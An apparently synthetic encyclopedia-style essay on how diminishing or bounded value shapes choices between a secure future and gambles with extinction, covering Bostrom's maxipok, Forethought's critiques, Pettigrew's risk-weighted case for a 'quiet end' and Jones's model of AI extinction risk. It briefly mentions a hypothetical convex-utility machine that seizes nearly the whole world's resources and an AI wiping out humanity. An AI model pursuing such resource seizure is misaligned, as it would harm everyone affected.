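# Securing a decent future or gambling for the best one: how diminishing value changes the choice

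## How the shape of value decides between a sure thing and a gamble

Decision theory studies how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. One of its basic problems is whether to take a sure thing or a gamble, such as a guaranteed fifty dollars or a coin toss for a hundred dollars or nothing. Philosophers and economists now ask the same question about humanity's future. Is it better to secure a decent future, safe and happy but small compared with what people could have achieved, or to take a course with some chance of the best achievable future and some chance of extinction?

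The choice between a sure thing and a gamble depends largely on how fast value grows with scale. If a future that puts a hundred times more resources to good use is a hundred times as good, even a slim chance of it can outweigh a guaranteed modest future. If extra resources add little once people already have a good deal, the guaranteed future is better at nearly any odds. People who agree about every probability can therefore recommend opposite policies, and several disputes about artificial intelligence (AI) involve this disagreement about value.

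### Measuring a future by gambles

"Twice as good" must be defined before it can be used in calculations. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, bases its definition on choices between gambles. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, has the value 0. A best feasible future, meaning one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go, has the value 1. The value of any other future F, written v(F), is the probability p at which a guarantee of F is exactly as good as a gamble that yields a best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. For example, a future has the value 0.5 if it is as good as an even chance of a best feasible future or extinction. A future worse than extinction has a negative value.

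A value function assigns such a number to every outcome. A gamble's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the better of two gambles is the one with the higher expected value. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 which rankings of gambles fit this scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the modern form, which has four conditions. First, the ranking must cover every pair of gambles. Second, if it ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C. Third, for any good, middling and bad outcome, there must be some probability at which the middling one is exactly as good as a gamble between the other two. Fourth, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, must leave their order unchanged, a condition called independence.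 A ranking that meets all four conditions determines the value function once a zero and a unit are chosen, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix a temperature scale.

A future that scores low on the scale need not be a bad place to live. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible one may sound barren, but that our own world with all its harm and pain removed might score no higher.

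### Linear, concave and bounded value

Value on the 0 to 1 scale has a shape only when plotted against some quantity, such as x, the share of all the resources humanity could ever reach that people put to the best use. Value is linear in x if it rises in proportion to x, so that twice the resources give twice the value. It is concave if each further unit adds less than the one before. If value is the square root of x, for instance, people need four times the resources to double it. Value is bounded if it never exceeds a fixed ceiling, however large the quantity grows. A smooth bounded function has to flatten out as it nears the ceiling, but a concave function can grow without limit, as the logarithm does.

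Value can also curve upward, so that each extra unit of resources adds more than the last. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an introductory online essay, describes a machine whose utility doubles with every extra unit of resources. It has already taken nearly the whole world, yet it stakes everything on a one-in-eighty-billion chance of seizing the last human's house. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such functions aside as very implausible, and the serious dispute is between linear and concave functions.

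A claim that value is concave is incomplete without the quantity it is concave in. Someone can hold that value is linear in the number of happy lives and still think it concave in money, since a rich society gets less happiness from another dollar than a poor one does. Economists usually measure consumption, which is why their standard utility functions are concave.

### The break-even probability

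Let S be the safe option and G the prize of the gamble, with extinction as the penalty for failure. A gamble that succeeds with probability p has the expected value p × v(G) + (1 − p) × 0, which is simply p × v(G). It is exactly as good as the safe option when p × v(G) = v(S), so the break-even probability is

p* = v(S) / v(G).

The gamble is better than the safe option only when the chance of winning is above the break-even probability, p*. If the prize is the best feasible future, v(G) is 1 and p* equals the value of the safe option.

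Suppose the safe option puts 1% of accessible resources to the best use for certain, while the gamble puts all of them to the best use with probability p and otherwise ends in extinction. With linear value, v(x) = x, the safe option is worth 0.01 and the gamble breaks even at a 1% chance of success. With square-root value, the safe option is worth √0.01 = 0.1 and the gamble breaks even at 10%. With the bounded function v(x) = 1 − e^(−500x), which climbs steeply and then levels off just under 1, the safe option is worth 1 − e^(−5), or about 0.993. The prize is worth almost exactly 1, so the gamble breaks even at about 99.3%. The table gives the break-even chance for other guaranteed shares.

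| Guaranteed share of resources | Linear: v = x | Square root: v = √x | Bounded: v = 1 − e^(−500x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 39% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | almost 100% |

Three people can choose between a guaranteed 1% of everything and a 5% chance of all of it. The person with linear value takes the gamble, which is worth five times as much as the guarantee. The person with square-root value refuses, because the gamble is worth 0.05 and the guarantee 0.1. If the chance rises to 50%, that person gambles too, and only the third, whose value function is bounded, keeps the sure thing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome goes further in the same direction, because it counts all acceptable outcomes as equally good.

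The bounded function implies strong caution in the bottom rows of its column but not in the top row, because at very small shares it is almost a straight line. Going from 0.01% to 0.02% of resources nearly doubles its value, from 0.049 to 0.095. The ceiling makes people cautious only when they are already somewhere near it. Predicting a person's choice therefore requires knowing how many resources it takes to get near the limit, as well as whether they think value has one.

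The break-even probability also depends on the value of failure. If that value is f instead of 0, the break-even probability becomes (v(S) − f) / (v(G) − f). Suppose a failed gamble leads to a future as bad as the best feasible future is good, so that f = −1. Even someone with linear value then needs a 50.5% chance of success before giving up the sure 1%. If failure instead leaves half the value of the safe option, f is 0.005 and a chance of about 0.5% is enough. Much of the practical disagreement about gambles is about f and has little to do with curvature.

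### Less on average, but less spread

A 5% chance of everything yields 5% of resources on average, but the person with square-root value prefers the sure 1%, because losing resources lowers value more than gaining the same amount raises it. Suppose this person holds a sure 25% of resources, with a value of 0.5. Losing it all would lower value by 0.5, and only winning the entire remaining 75% would raise it by as much. A coin toss between everything and nothing is therefore exactly as good to this person as the sure 25%, although it yields 50% on average. The person with the bounded function would accept far less in place of the same toss, about 0.14% of resources.

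By Jensen's inequality, if value is a concave function of resources, the expected value of a gamble is never greater than the value of its average outcome. A person with concave value may choose a sure thing over a gamble that offers more resources on average. They are still choosing the option with the higher expected value, just as a person with linear value does.

### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call common-sense utopia, which is a good test of how sharply the value curve would have to bend to match most people's intuitions about such choices. In this future, a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Collaboration and bargaining have replaced war. Earth is an unspoiled natural paradise, and animals suffer very little. They compare a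 guarantee of this future with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction.

On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of the best future is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Common-sense utopia stays within our solar system, whereas humanity could in principle affect 20 billion galaxies. Even an ideal society that filled the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. The 0.001% chance is worth about one hundred-thousandth of that value, some 200,000 times as much as the Milky Way society. Everyday judgement strongly favours the guarantee, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that it seems bizarre to prefer a very slim chance of the best to a guarantee of something extraordinarily good. Philosophers call a view fanatical when it lets tiny probabilities of enormous value override everything else, and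 the wish to avoid fanaticism is a main motive for thinking that value has a ceiling.

Ordinary concavity is not enough to justify the everyday preference for the sure thing, though. The square root of one 20-billionth gives the galaxy-wide society a value of about 0.000007, still less than the long shot. The bounded function in the table also fails, because it is almost linear at that scale. A logarithm can justify refusing the long shot. If a galaxy holds a hundred billion stars, resources are counted in star systems, and value grows with the logarithm of one plus that count, a society around a single star is worth about 0.014. Its members would refuse the 0.001% shot but accept one at 2%. To refuse a shot at 50%, as many people surely would, someone needs a function that reaches half its maximum value by the time humanity has filled one solar system out of some two thousand billion billion.

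Moorhouse and MacAskill think ceilings that low are hard to defend, and they first ask what the ceiling is supposed to limit. If it limits the value of the universe as a whole, it hardly affects human choices. The universe is probably enormous and may well contain many other civilisations, so humanity could add only a little to a large total, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over small changes. For example, suppose value is the square root of all the good in the universe, and the rest of the universe already holds a hundred times as much good as humanity could ever create. The break-even chance in the 1% against 100% example then drops from 10% to 1.0%, the same as for linear value.

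So the ceiling would have to apply to the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. Strangely, a person who judges this way can prefer option A to option B even though B is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value in the universe. The method of counting bad things also matters. If we put separate ceilings on goods and bads and treat them symmetrically, a civilisation spread over every reachable star, with a single star system's worth of suffering in it, loses more than half of the achievable value. If we instead subtract bads from goods before applying the ceiling, a million galaxies of misery, a million galaxies of happiness and one common-sense utopia around one star add up to a mostly great future.

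These costs are serious, but anyone on the other side has to accept near-certain extinction for a 0.001% chance. A person can also keep linear value and still decline the gamble. A footnote to *No Easy Eutopia* explains that a view about which prospects are more valuable can be combined with a prohibition on fanatical gambles, and another mentions the thought that it is wrong to run large risks on other people's behalf. The prohibition then settles the choice instead of the value function, and anyone who adopts it must say how large a gamble it forbids.

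Most people are not certain of any of these views, and averaging them is awkward. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who splits their belief equally among three views, an unbounded one on which common-sense utopia has a value of 0.0001 and two bounded ones on which it has a value of 0.8. The plain average is 0.53, so this person would want slightly better than even odds before gambling. But the plain average assumes that the same amount is at stake between extinction and the best feasible future on all three views. When astronomers began to learn around the 1920s that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than people had supposed, anyone averaging this way would have had to cut the unbounded view's influence to less than a billionth of what it had been.

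Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore try other ways of putting the views on a common scale, and test them on a more realistic pair of options. The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with 5% each for a near-best future and for extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. On the plain average, the safety-focused option wins by a huge margin. If one assumes instead that all the views have the same typical spread of value across possible futures, it wins narrowly. If one builds the scale from cases where two views agree, such as how bad a given amount of suffering is, the upside-focused option comes out far ahead. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no firm conclusion about the options, though they think the more plausible methods give the unbounded view more weight. That seems fair, since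 the result depends so heavily on the choice of scale.

### Diminishing value and aversion to risk

Some people prefer the sure thing even though value does not diminish for them. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, describes two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy, so the second $50 is worth less to her than the first. Bob would enjoy the second $50 just as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory, the standard theory, has to describe both of them as valuing the second $50 less than the first, which is false of Bob.

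In Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, a gamble is worth its worst outcome plus the possible gain above it, weighted by a function of the gain's probability, r(p). The standard theory weights the gain by p itself. A cautious person has a convex function, such as r(p) = p², which gives the gain less weight than its probability. Someone with this function who values money linearly would value the coin toss for $100 at $25, because a probability of 1/2 gets a weight of 1/4.

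Diminishing value and risk aversion can give the same break-even chance. In the choice between a sure 1% and a chance at 100%, a person with linear value and r(p) = p² breaks even where p² = 0.01, at a 10% chance, just as a person with square-root value does. The two differ if there is already an even chance of the best feasible future whatever anyone chooses, so that the choice matters only in the other half of cases. The person with square-root value still needs a 10% chance of success in that half, as independence requires. The risk-averse person's threshold falls to about 1.5%, because the safe option was attractive for its certainty and no longer guarantees a particular outcome.

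Economists blur the distinction by calling the measure of how sharply a utility function bends a "risk-aversion coefficient", though the bend is Alice's trait and not Bob's. The difference matters when some futures are worse than extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, combines linear value in total happiness with a moderately risk-averse weighting. His model includes a one-in-ten-million chance of a billion years of misery. This worst case gets so much weight that donating towards a peaceful end to humanity ranks above doing nothing, which ranks above reducing the risk of extinction. Pettigrew leaves open whether to accept the result or reject one of the premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics also worry that people who follow risk-weighted theories will make plans and later abandon them,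 and will sometimes turn down free information.

### Why AI makes the choice pressing

For most of history nobody could decide what share of the reachable universe humanity would use. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that settling other star systems looks feasible and even likely if humanity survives, and that settlement could begin within years or decades if AI drives an explosive expansion of industry. The earliest settlers would capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available, and they might keep them, since a solar system may be easier to defend than to attack. People who have not yet worked out whether value is linear could then end up deciding who may claim those resources and how much danger to accept along the way. Some of those decisions would lock in values or holders of power more or less permanently.

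## Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome: Bostrom's rule and its critics

Each year that humanity delays settling other star systems wastes energy that could have supported people. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many. He supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds about 10^13 stars, and that an advanced civilisation could draw 10^42 computing operations a second from each. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so the supercluster could run 10^38 simulated people at once. If each lives for about a century, a century's delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 for every second. A more conservative estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, is still over ten trillion fewer lives for every second of delay.

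Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing existential risk should take priority over developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could speed up or slow down settlement by years or decades at most. A delay of that length would lose far less of the future than an existential catastrophe, which would destroy nearly all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom estimated that cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He advised utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, to replace "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" with "Minimize existential risk!".

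That calculation uses linear value. Bostrom assumes that the aim is something like maximising the expected number of worthwhile lives, and that nobody's welfare counts for less because many other happy people exist. He allows that part of the good, such as diversity, may grow more slowly as the population increases, but the conclusion still holds as long as some other significant part grows in proportion to the population. The argument doesn't depend on risk aversion or diminishing returns.

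Diminishing value would have made the case for waiting even stronger. Suppose that good accumulates steadily for a billion years and that a delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 1% to nothing. A delay of up to 10 million years is then worth accepting with linear value, about 20 million with square-root value, and about 990 million with the bounded function 1 − e^(−500x). Safety therefore comes before speed under both linear and concave value, but the two lead to different choices when safety means giving up a permanent share of the future.

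Bostrom considers diminishing value for people who care only about those alive today. Extinction would cost each of the six billion people then living about 40 years of life, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. The stakes are far higher if some of those people might live long enough to benefit from settling the stars, and Bostrom thinks it unwise to put that chance below 1%. How much a 1% chance of astronomical wealth is worth depends on how quickly wealth stops improving a life. Bill Gates's life does not seem dramatically better than the lives of many people of modest means, but future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, with no clear point at which the gains shrink. If they do not shrink, the small chance of astronomical wealth matters most, and people with this view have to weigh speed against safety, because some of those they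 care about will die during any delay.

### What counts as an acceptable outcome

Bostrom had already put the priority of safety into a rule of thumb, maxipok, in *Existential Risks* (2002). Under this rule, people acting for the good of humankind should maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He thought it misguided to put the chance of such a catastrophe below 25%. He called maxipok a kind of satisficing rule, which looks for an outcome that is good enough, and distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the act with the best worst case. Nobody can rule out extinction completely, since a collapse of empty space that began in a distant galaxy could reach Earth at any moment. The worst case is therefore extinction whatever people do, and anyone following maximin might as well enjoy the time that is left.

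On the 0 to 1 scale, following maxipok amounts to using a value function with a single step, where every outcome below some threshold counts as 0 and every outcome above it as 1. The position of the threshold can reverse the earlier choice between a guaranteed 1% of all resources and a 5% chance of everything. If a permanent 1% is acceptable, the guarantee gives a 100% chance of an acceptable outcome and the gamble only 5%, so a follower of the rule takes the guarantee. But Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If settling for 1% is such a loss, the guarantee gives no chance of an acceptable outcome, and the same person would prefer even a one-in-a-million chance of everything.

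For someone who values resources linearly, a common-sense utopia confined to one solar system is surely a drastic loss, because it leaves almost all the reachable resources unused. Maxipok therefore gives people a reason to secure a decent future only if they already think such a future has much of the value available. Bostrom left it vague how much loss counts as drastic. In an appendix, he imagines a future in which beings who spend resources on play and other "hobbies" lose ground to beings who only compete. If property rights protect the hobbyists, their share of the total shrinks but doesn't vanish, and he writes that this may or may not count as an existential disaster, depending on how much potential is lost.

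### Surviving, and the value of what survives

Reducing the risk of catastrophe is one way of improving humanity's prospects, and it need not be the best. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepted that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important but argued that a much broader class of actions may affect it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) develops the objection with a formula for the gain in expected value from an action x, compared with a baseline b in which people simply waste the time or money they control:

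ΔEV = (P_x − P_b) K_b + P_x (K_x − K_b).

P_x is the probability that no existential catastrophe happens if people take the action, and K_x is the expected value of the future in that case. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline. Since catastrophe has value 0, an action's expected value is P × K. The formula is the difference P_x K_x − P_b K_b, rearranged by subtracting and adding P_x K_b.

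Forethought calls (P_x − P_b) K_b the action's existential impact, which is the gain from making survival more likely, with the value of survival held at its baseline. It calls P_x (K_x − K_b) the trajectory impact, which is the gain from making the future better if humanity survives, multiplied by the chance that it does. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and that the expected value of its future if it does is 0.5. Raising the chance to 81% adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Raising the value to 0.51 adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. If both improvements take the same resources, people should work on the quality of the future, and the same is true whenever P is larger than K.

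Existential impact and trajectory impact can also conflict. In a case that Forethought calls Strong World Government, advanced bioweapons let small terrorist groups kill everyone on Earth. The world's governments can form a single strong government, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, taking 5% off the value of civilisation at all future times. If survival without the world government has a value of 1, expected value is 0.99 without it and 0.95 with it. The existential impact is a gain of 0.01 and the trajectory impact a loss of 0.05. Maxipok still favours the world government, because a 5% loss is not drastic and the outcome remains acceptable. Forming it would have higher expected value only if it removed a risk above 5%.

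Bostrom called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, so one invented case does not refute it. Forethought attacks a stronger and more exact claim, that in the highest-stakes decisions any action close to the best overall must also be close to the best on existential impact alone. Someone can reject that claim and still find maxipok a useful guide, especially among rivals, who may agree to avoid destroying the world long before they agree on how to use it, so critics need to offer a better guide. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) propose a wider set of "grand challenges", which Forethought defines as events where people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These include settling the rights of digital beings and dividing resources in space.

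### Futures that are near-worthless or near-best

Trajectory impact almost disappears if every future without a catastrophe is about equally good, because K_x − K_b is then close to zero whatever anyone does. Maximising expected value would then mean maximising the chance of avoiding catastrophe, as Bostrom's rule requires. In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom wrote that existential risk is a useful concept to the extent that likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. Forethought uses the name Dichotomy for the assumption that futures fall into two clusters and no action can move the future outside them, and it examines several reasons for believing this assumption.

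Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations might move over time towards the best possible course. This could happen because personal wants have diminishing returns and moral wants do not. A person who already has every comfort gains little from another galaxy's worth, but someone who wants to do good can always do more, so even a weak wish to do good would eventually determine how most of an enormous fortune is spent. Forethought replies that wants without diminishing returns need not be moral. Some people might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems. Someone who wants to be richer than everyone else is satisfied once he is the richest, but if many people share this wish, no amount of wealth satisfies them all. Those who do act on moral conviction may be mistaken, and might build endless temples to a favoured god. A permanent dictator could learn what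 is good and not care, or could avoid arguments that might change his mind.

Two clusters could also form under linear value if the best uses of resources were vastly better than all others, perhaps a thousand times better. Almost any society that did not aim at those uses, even a pleasant one, would then be close to worthless by comparison. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings follow the same pattern. Forethought also asks readers to choose between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives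 and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, with ten neutral years otherwise. Its intuition is that the guarantee is better, or at least not clearly worse, which counts against a thousandfold difference. Human intuitions may be a poor guide here, since people did not evolve to be happy, and Forethought remains agnostic.

Different groups may also divide up the resources of space. If value is linear and the groups that pursue the best uses hold 30% of the resources, the future is worth at least 30% of the best one. A small change in their share would then change the future's value without causing or preventing a catastrophe. The objection is strongest if there are only a few groups, because the average across a great many might be much the same in every future. K would then be hard to change, and the main task would again be to survive until the resources are divided.

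Another defence of maxipok, which doesn't assume that outcomes fall into clusters, is that the effects of everything except existential catastrophe may fade over time. Forethought answers that this would support a different rule, maximising the chance that civilisation of human origin survives. People following that rule would not work on making AI safe, because an AI that wiped out humanity would carry on a civilisation that humans had started. Forethought also thinks lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, since AI could enforce an institution's rules indefinitely.

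A low ceiling on value is the most direct way to get two clusters of outcomes, one near zero and one near the maximum. If value levels off early, as the function 1 − e^(−500x) does at about 1% of reachable resources, surviving civilisations of very different sizes all come close to the maximum value. Extinction is worth 0, and few likely futures lie in between. The ceiling must be low enough for most surviving futures to come near it, but high enough that humanity is not near it already. If humanity were already near it, extinction would lose little value and there would be no reason to put the far future first.

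### The world government under a ceiling

In the Strong World Government case, the 5% is a loss of value, so the shape of the value function cannot change the answer. Suppose instead that the 5% is a loss of quantity, because each life in the authoritarian world is a little worse and total welfare falls by 5%. Let x be total welfare as a share of what the free world would achieve. The status quo has a 99% chance of surviving at x = 1, so its expected value is 0.99 on every value function. The value of the world government depends on which function is used. The bounded function here is 1 − e^(−10x), rescaled so that x = 1 has the value 1.

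| Value function | Status quo | World government | Largest permanent loss of welfare worth accepting to remove a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1% |
| Square root | 0.99 | 0.975 | 2% |
| Bounded, 1 − e^(−10x) | 0.99 | 0.99997 | 54% |

With the bounded function, a 5% loss of welfare lowers value by only about 0.003%, so the world government is clearly better. Someone with this function would permanently give up more than half of all future welfare to remove a 1% risk of extinction. Someone with square-root value would still refuse the government. Mildly diminishing value is therefore not enough to change the choice, but an upper bound on value can justify a safe, mediocre and permanent arrangement.

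The result also depends on what the ceiling limits. Someone may think that a hundred billion free people are nearly as good as a trillion, but that a hundred billion people under authoritarian control are far worse than the same number of free people. The ceiling limits the value they place on population size but not on freedom, so the table does not describe their view.

### Why a ceiling need not mean caution

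The table measures x from zero, as if nothing of value existed apart from humanity's future. If value instead depends on all the good in the universe, the curve is nearly straight over humanity's small part of it, as in the earlier square-root example. Suppose value is √(B + x), where x runs from 0 to 1 and B, the good elsewhere, is a million. Humanity's whole future raises value from 1,000 to about 1,000.0005. A future with the world government adds almost exactly 95% as much, instead of the 97.5% in the table, so the status quo is better, as it is with linear value. Forethought draws the same conclusion about bounded value, and finds it absurd that the best act today should depend on how ancient societies or aliens fared.

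The conclusion fails for some curves. If value is 1 − e^(−10(B + x)), adding B multiplies the difference between any two outcomes by the same factor, e^(−10B), so every choice stays the same and the world government is still the better option. But when B is a million, the factor is so small that humanity's whole future adds almost nothing to the value of the universe. Someone who wants a ceiling to justify caution, and also wants the future to matter, has to apply the ceiling to the difference humanity makes, which has the odd results described earlier.

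Bad futures cause a worse problem. Forethought imagines a hell that uses all the resources of the solar system to keep a huge number of beings in excruciating pain through very long lives. A decision-maker can let this happen or use a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly beforehand or make the hell ten times as large. If there were a limit to how bad things could be, like the limit to how good they could be, ten hells would be hardly worse than one, and the technology would be worth using even if the larger hell was very likely. Forethought finds it more plausible that ten hells are ten times as bad, so the technology is worth using only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. However bad a hell is, it seems that making it much bigger could always make it twice as bad.

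If the value of a future has a ceiling but no floor, even a tiny chance of a terrible future can outweigh the prospect of a good one. Suppose that common-sense utopia in one solar system is already close to the ceiling, and that the reachable universe holds roughly 10^22 star systems. A universe devoted entirely to suffering would then be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who gives it a probability of more than one in 10^22 must judge humanity's survival bad in expectation, and might conclude that promoting extinction is among the best things to do. Such a universe may be very unlikely, since few people want it and beings able to end their own lives would have little reason to endure it, but nobody can have grounds for a probability as low as one in 10^22. People who want the caution of a ceiling therefore need a floor as well, and must then accept that when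 a future is already near the floor, ten times as much suffering makes it little worse.

### Pettigrew's case for a quiet end

Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion without a ceiling, by combining linear value with Buchak's risk weighting. He considers a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that works to prevent extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a painless end to humanity. The Fund lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the Foundation raises it by the same amount. He measures the value of four possible futures in years of extraordinarily happy life. The last column gives each future's weight when r(p) = p^1.5.

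| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000003% |
| A long mediocre or shorter happy future | 10^11 | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 0.000015% |

In plain expected value, the happy billion years contribute 10^14 and the miserable ones subtract only 10^12. Giving to the Fund adds about a billion happy life-years, compared with roughly 7,000 ordinary ones from saving a hundred young children. The risk weighting cuts the weight of the happy billion years by a factor of more than 300 and raises the weight of the miserable ones by half. They then contribute about 3 × 10^11 and −1.5 × 10^12, so a longer future is bad on balance and the Foundation becomes the best choice. A person with this weighting is only moderately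 cautious and would value an even chance of seeing 100 new species of bird or none about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

Pettigrew then extends the argument to donors who are not risk-averse. He describes eight roped climbers whose leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to continue up a section where a fall would badly injure everyone. Five would go on and three would turn back, although all eight agree on the probabilities and on how good each result would be. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because a choice that might harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a donor who does not mind risk may have to choose for them as a risk-averse person would.

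Pettigrew answers several objections. Counting animals and digital minds increases the possible suffering along with the possible happiness, so it does not help the Fund. Art and science might add value to the happy future without adding badness to the miserable one, but with the weighting p^1.5 they would have to make the happy future more than about two and a half times as good to reverse the ranking. People may want humanity to continue, or may owe it to past generations, but Pettigrew thinks those people wanted a good continuation. Another objection is that risk-weighted choices can go against what everyone affected prefers. In Pettigrew's example, two people with different attitudes to risk both prefer one option, although the other is certain to produce more total happiness. He replies that any plausible theory that aims at total happiness would overrule them, so the example does not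 count against risk weighting in particular.

The ranking is less secure than these replies suggest. Pettigrew finds that the Foundation ranks first whatever the chance of extinction, but the chance he gives the happy billion years matters much more. He assumes that the happy billion years are a hundred times as likely as the miserable ones. On that assumption, with the weighting p^1.5, giving to the Fund becomes better than doing nothing once the happy future has a probability above about one in 10,000, only ten times his figure. With the stronger weighting p², the threshold is about 1%. Someone who gives the happy future a 10% chance would need a weighting of about p³ to prefer the Foundation, and would then value the even chance of 100 birds at fewer than 13. Few people are that cautious about birds, though they might be about a billion years of misery.

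Pettigrew also considers a case where both charities spend part of the money on raising the odds of good futures over bad ones, should humanity survive. With the weighting p^1.5, a modest improvement in those odds is enough to make the Fund the better choice, but with p², the Foundation is still the better choice even if the spending multiplies the odds of the happy billion years over the miserable ones by eighteen.

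## How much extinction risk to accept for the benefits of AI: the models of Jones and Bostrom

Pettigrew's donor weighed a billion happy years against a billion miserable ones. A more ordinary way to judge a dangerous technology is to ask how it would affect people's incomes, health and chance of dying early. Economists have tools for this, because they have long estimated how much money people want in return for a small risk of death. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) used those tools to work out how much extinction risk a society should accept for the growth that AI might bring.

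### Using a dangerous AI until life becomes too valuable to risk

In the first of Jones's two models, society's only choice is the number of years, T, for which to use an advanced AI. During use, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year carries a probability δ of human extinction. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that any survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

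An imagined planner picks the T that gives the highest expected utility, e^(−δT) × u(c). Here u(c) is the yearly utility of someone who consumes c, and being dead counts as 0. One more year of use costs each person a probability δ of losing u(c). It also adds g × c to consumption, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The planner should stop when the cost has risen to match the gain, so that δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c). Rearranged, this is

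v(c) = g / δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Economists typically value a 40-year-old American's life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 remaining years. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6. The size of the population and the weight given to later years do not affect the rule, because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

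As people grow richer, another dollar means less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so v rises until it reaches g/δ. Its speed depends on the utility function. Jones uses the standard economic one:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

The risk-aversion coefficient γ sets how fast extra consumption loses value. Every doubling of consumption divides the utility of the next dollar by 2^γ. Utility is linear when γ is 0 and logarithmic when γ is 1, and in both cases it grows without limit. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as people get richer, so utility never exceeds ū. Jones sets today's consumption at 1 and chooses ū so that v is 6 at that level, whatever γ is.

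He then supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, and that each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction. The ratio g/δ is 10, so the planner should use the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
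| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, v(c) is 6 + log c, so it reaches 10 only when consumption has risen by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity for a two-in-three chance of making everyone 55 times as rich, which is about the gap between the United States and the least developed countries today. With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%.

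At a yearly risk of 2%, the ratio g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never turns the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. The cutoff is a yearly risk of 10%/6, or about 1.7%. Below it, a planner with logarithmic utility oddly accepts a higher total risk of extinction when the AI is safer. If the yearly risk is 0.5%, this planner should use the AI for 140 years and accept a 50% total risk. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total risk approaches 63%. With γ = 2, a yearly risk of 0.5% means 11 years of use and a total risk of about 5%.

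### How close people already are to the ceiling

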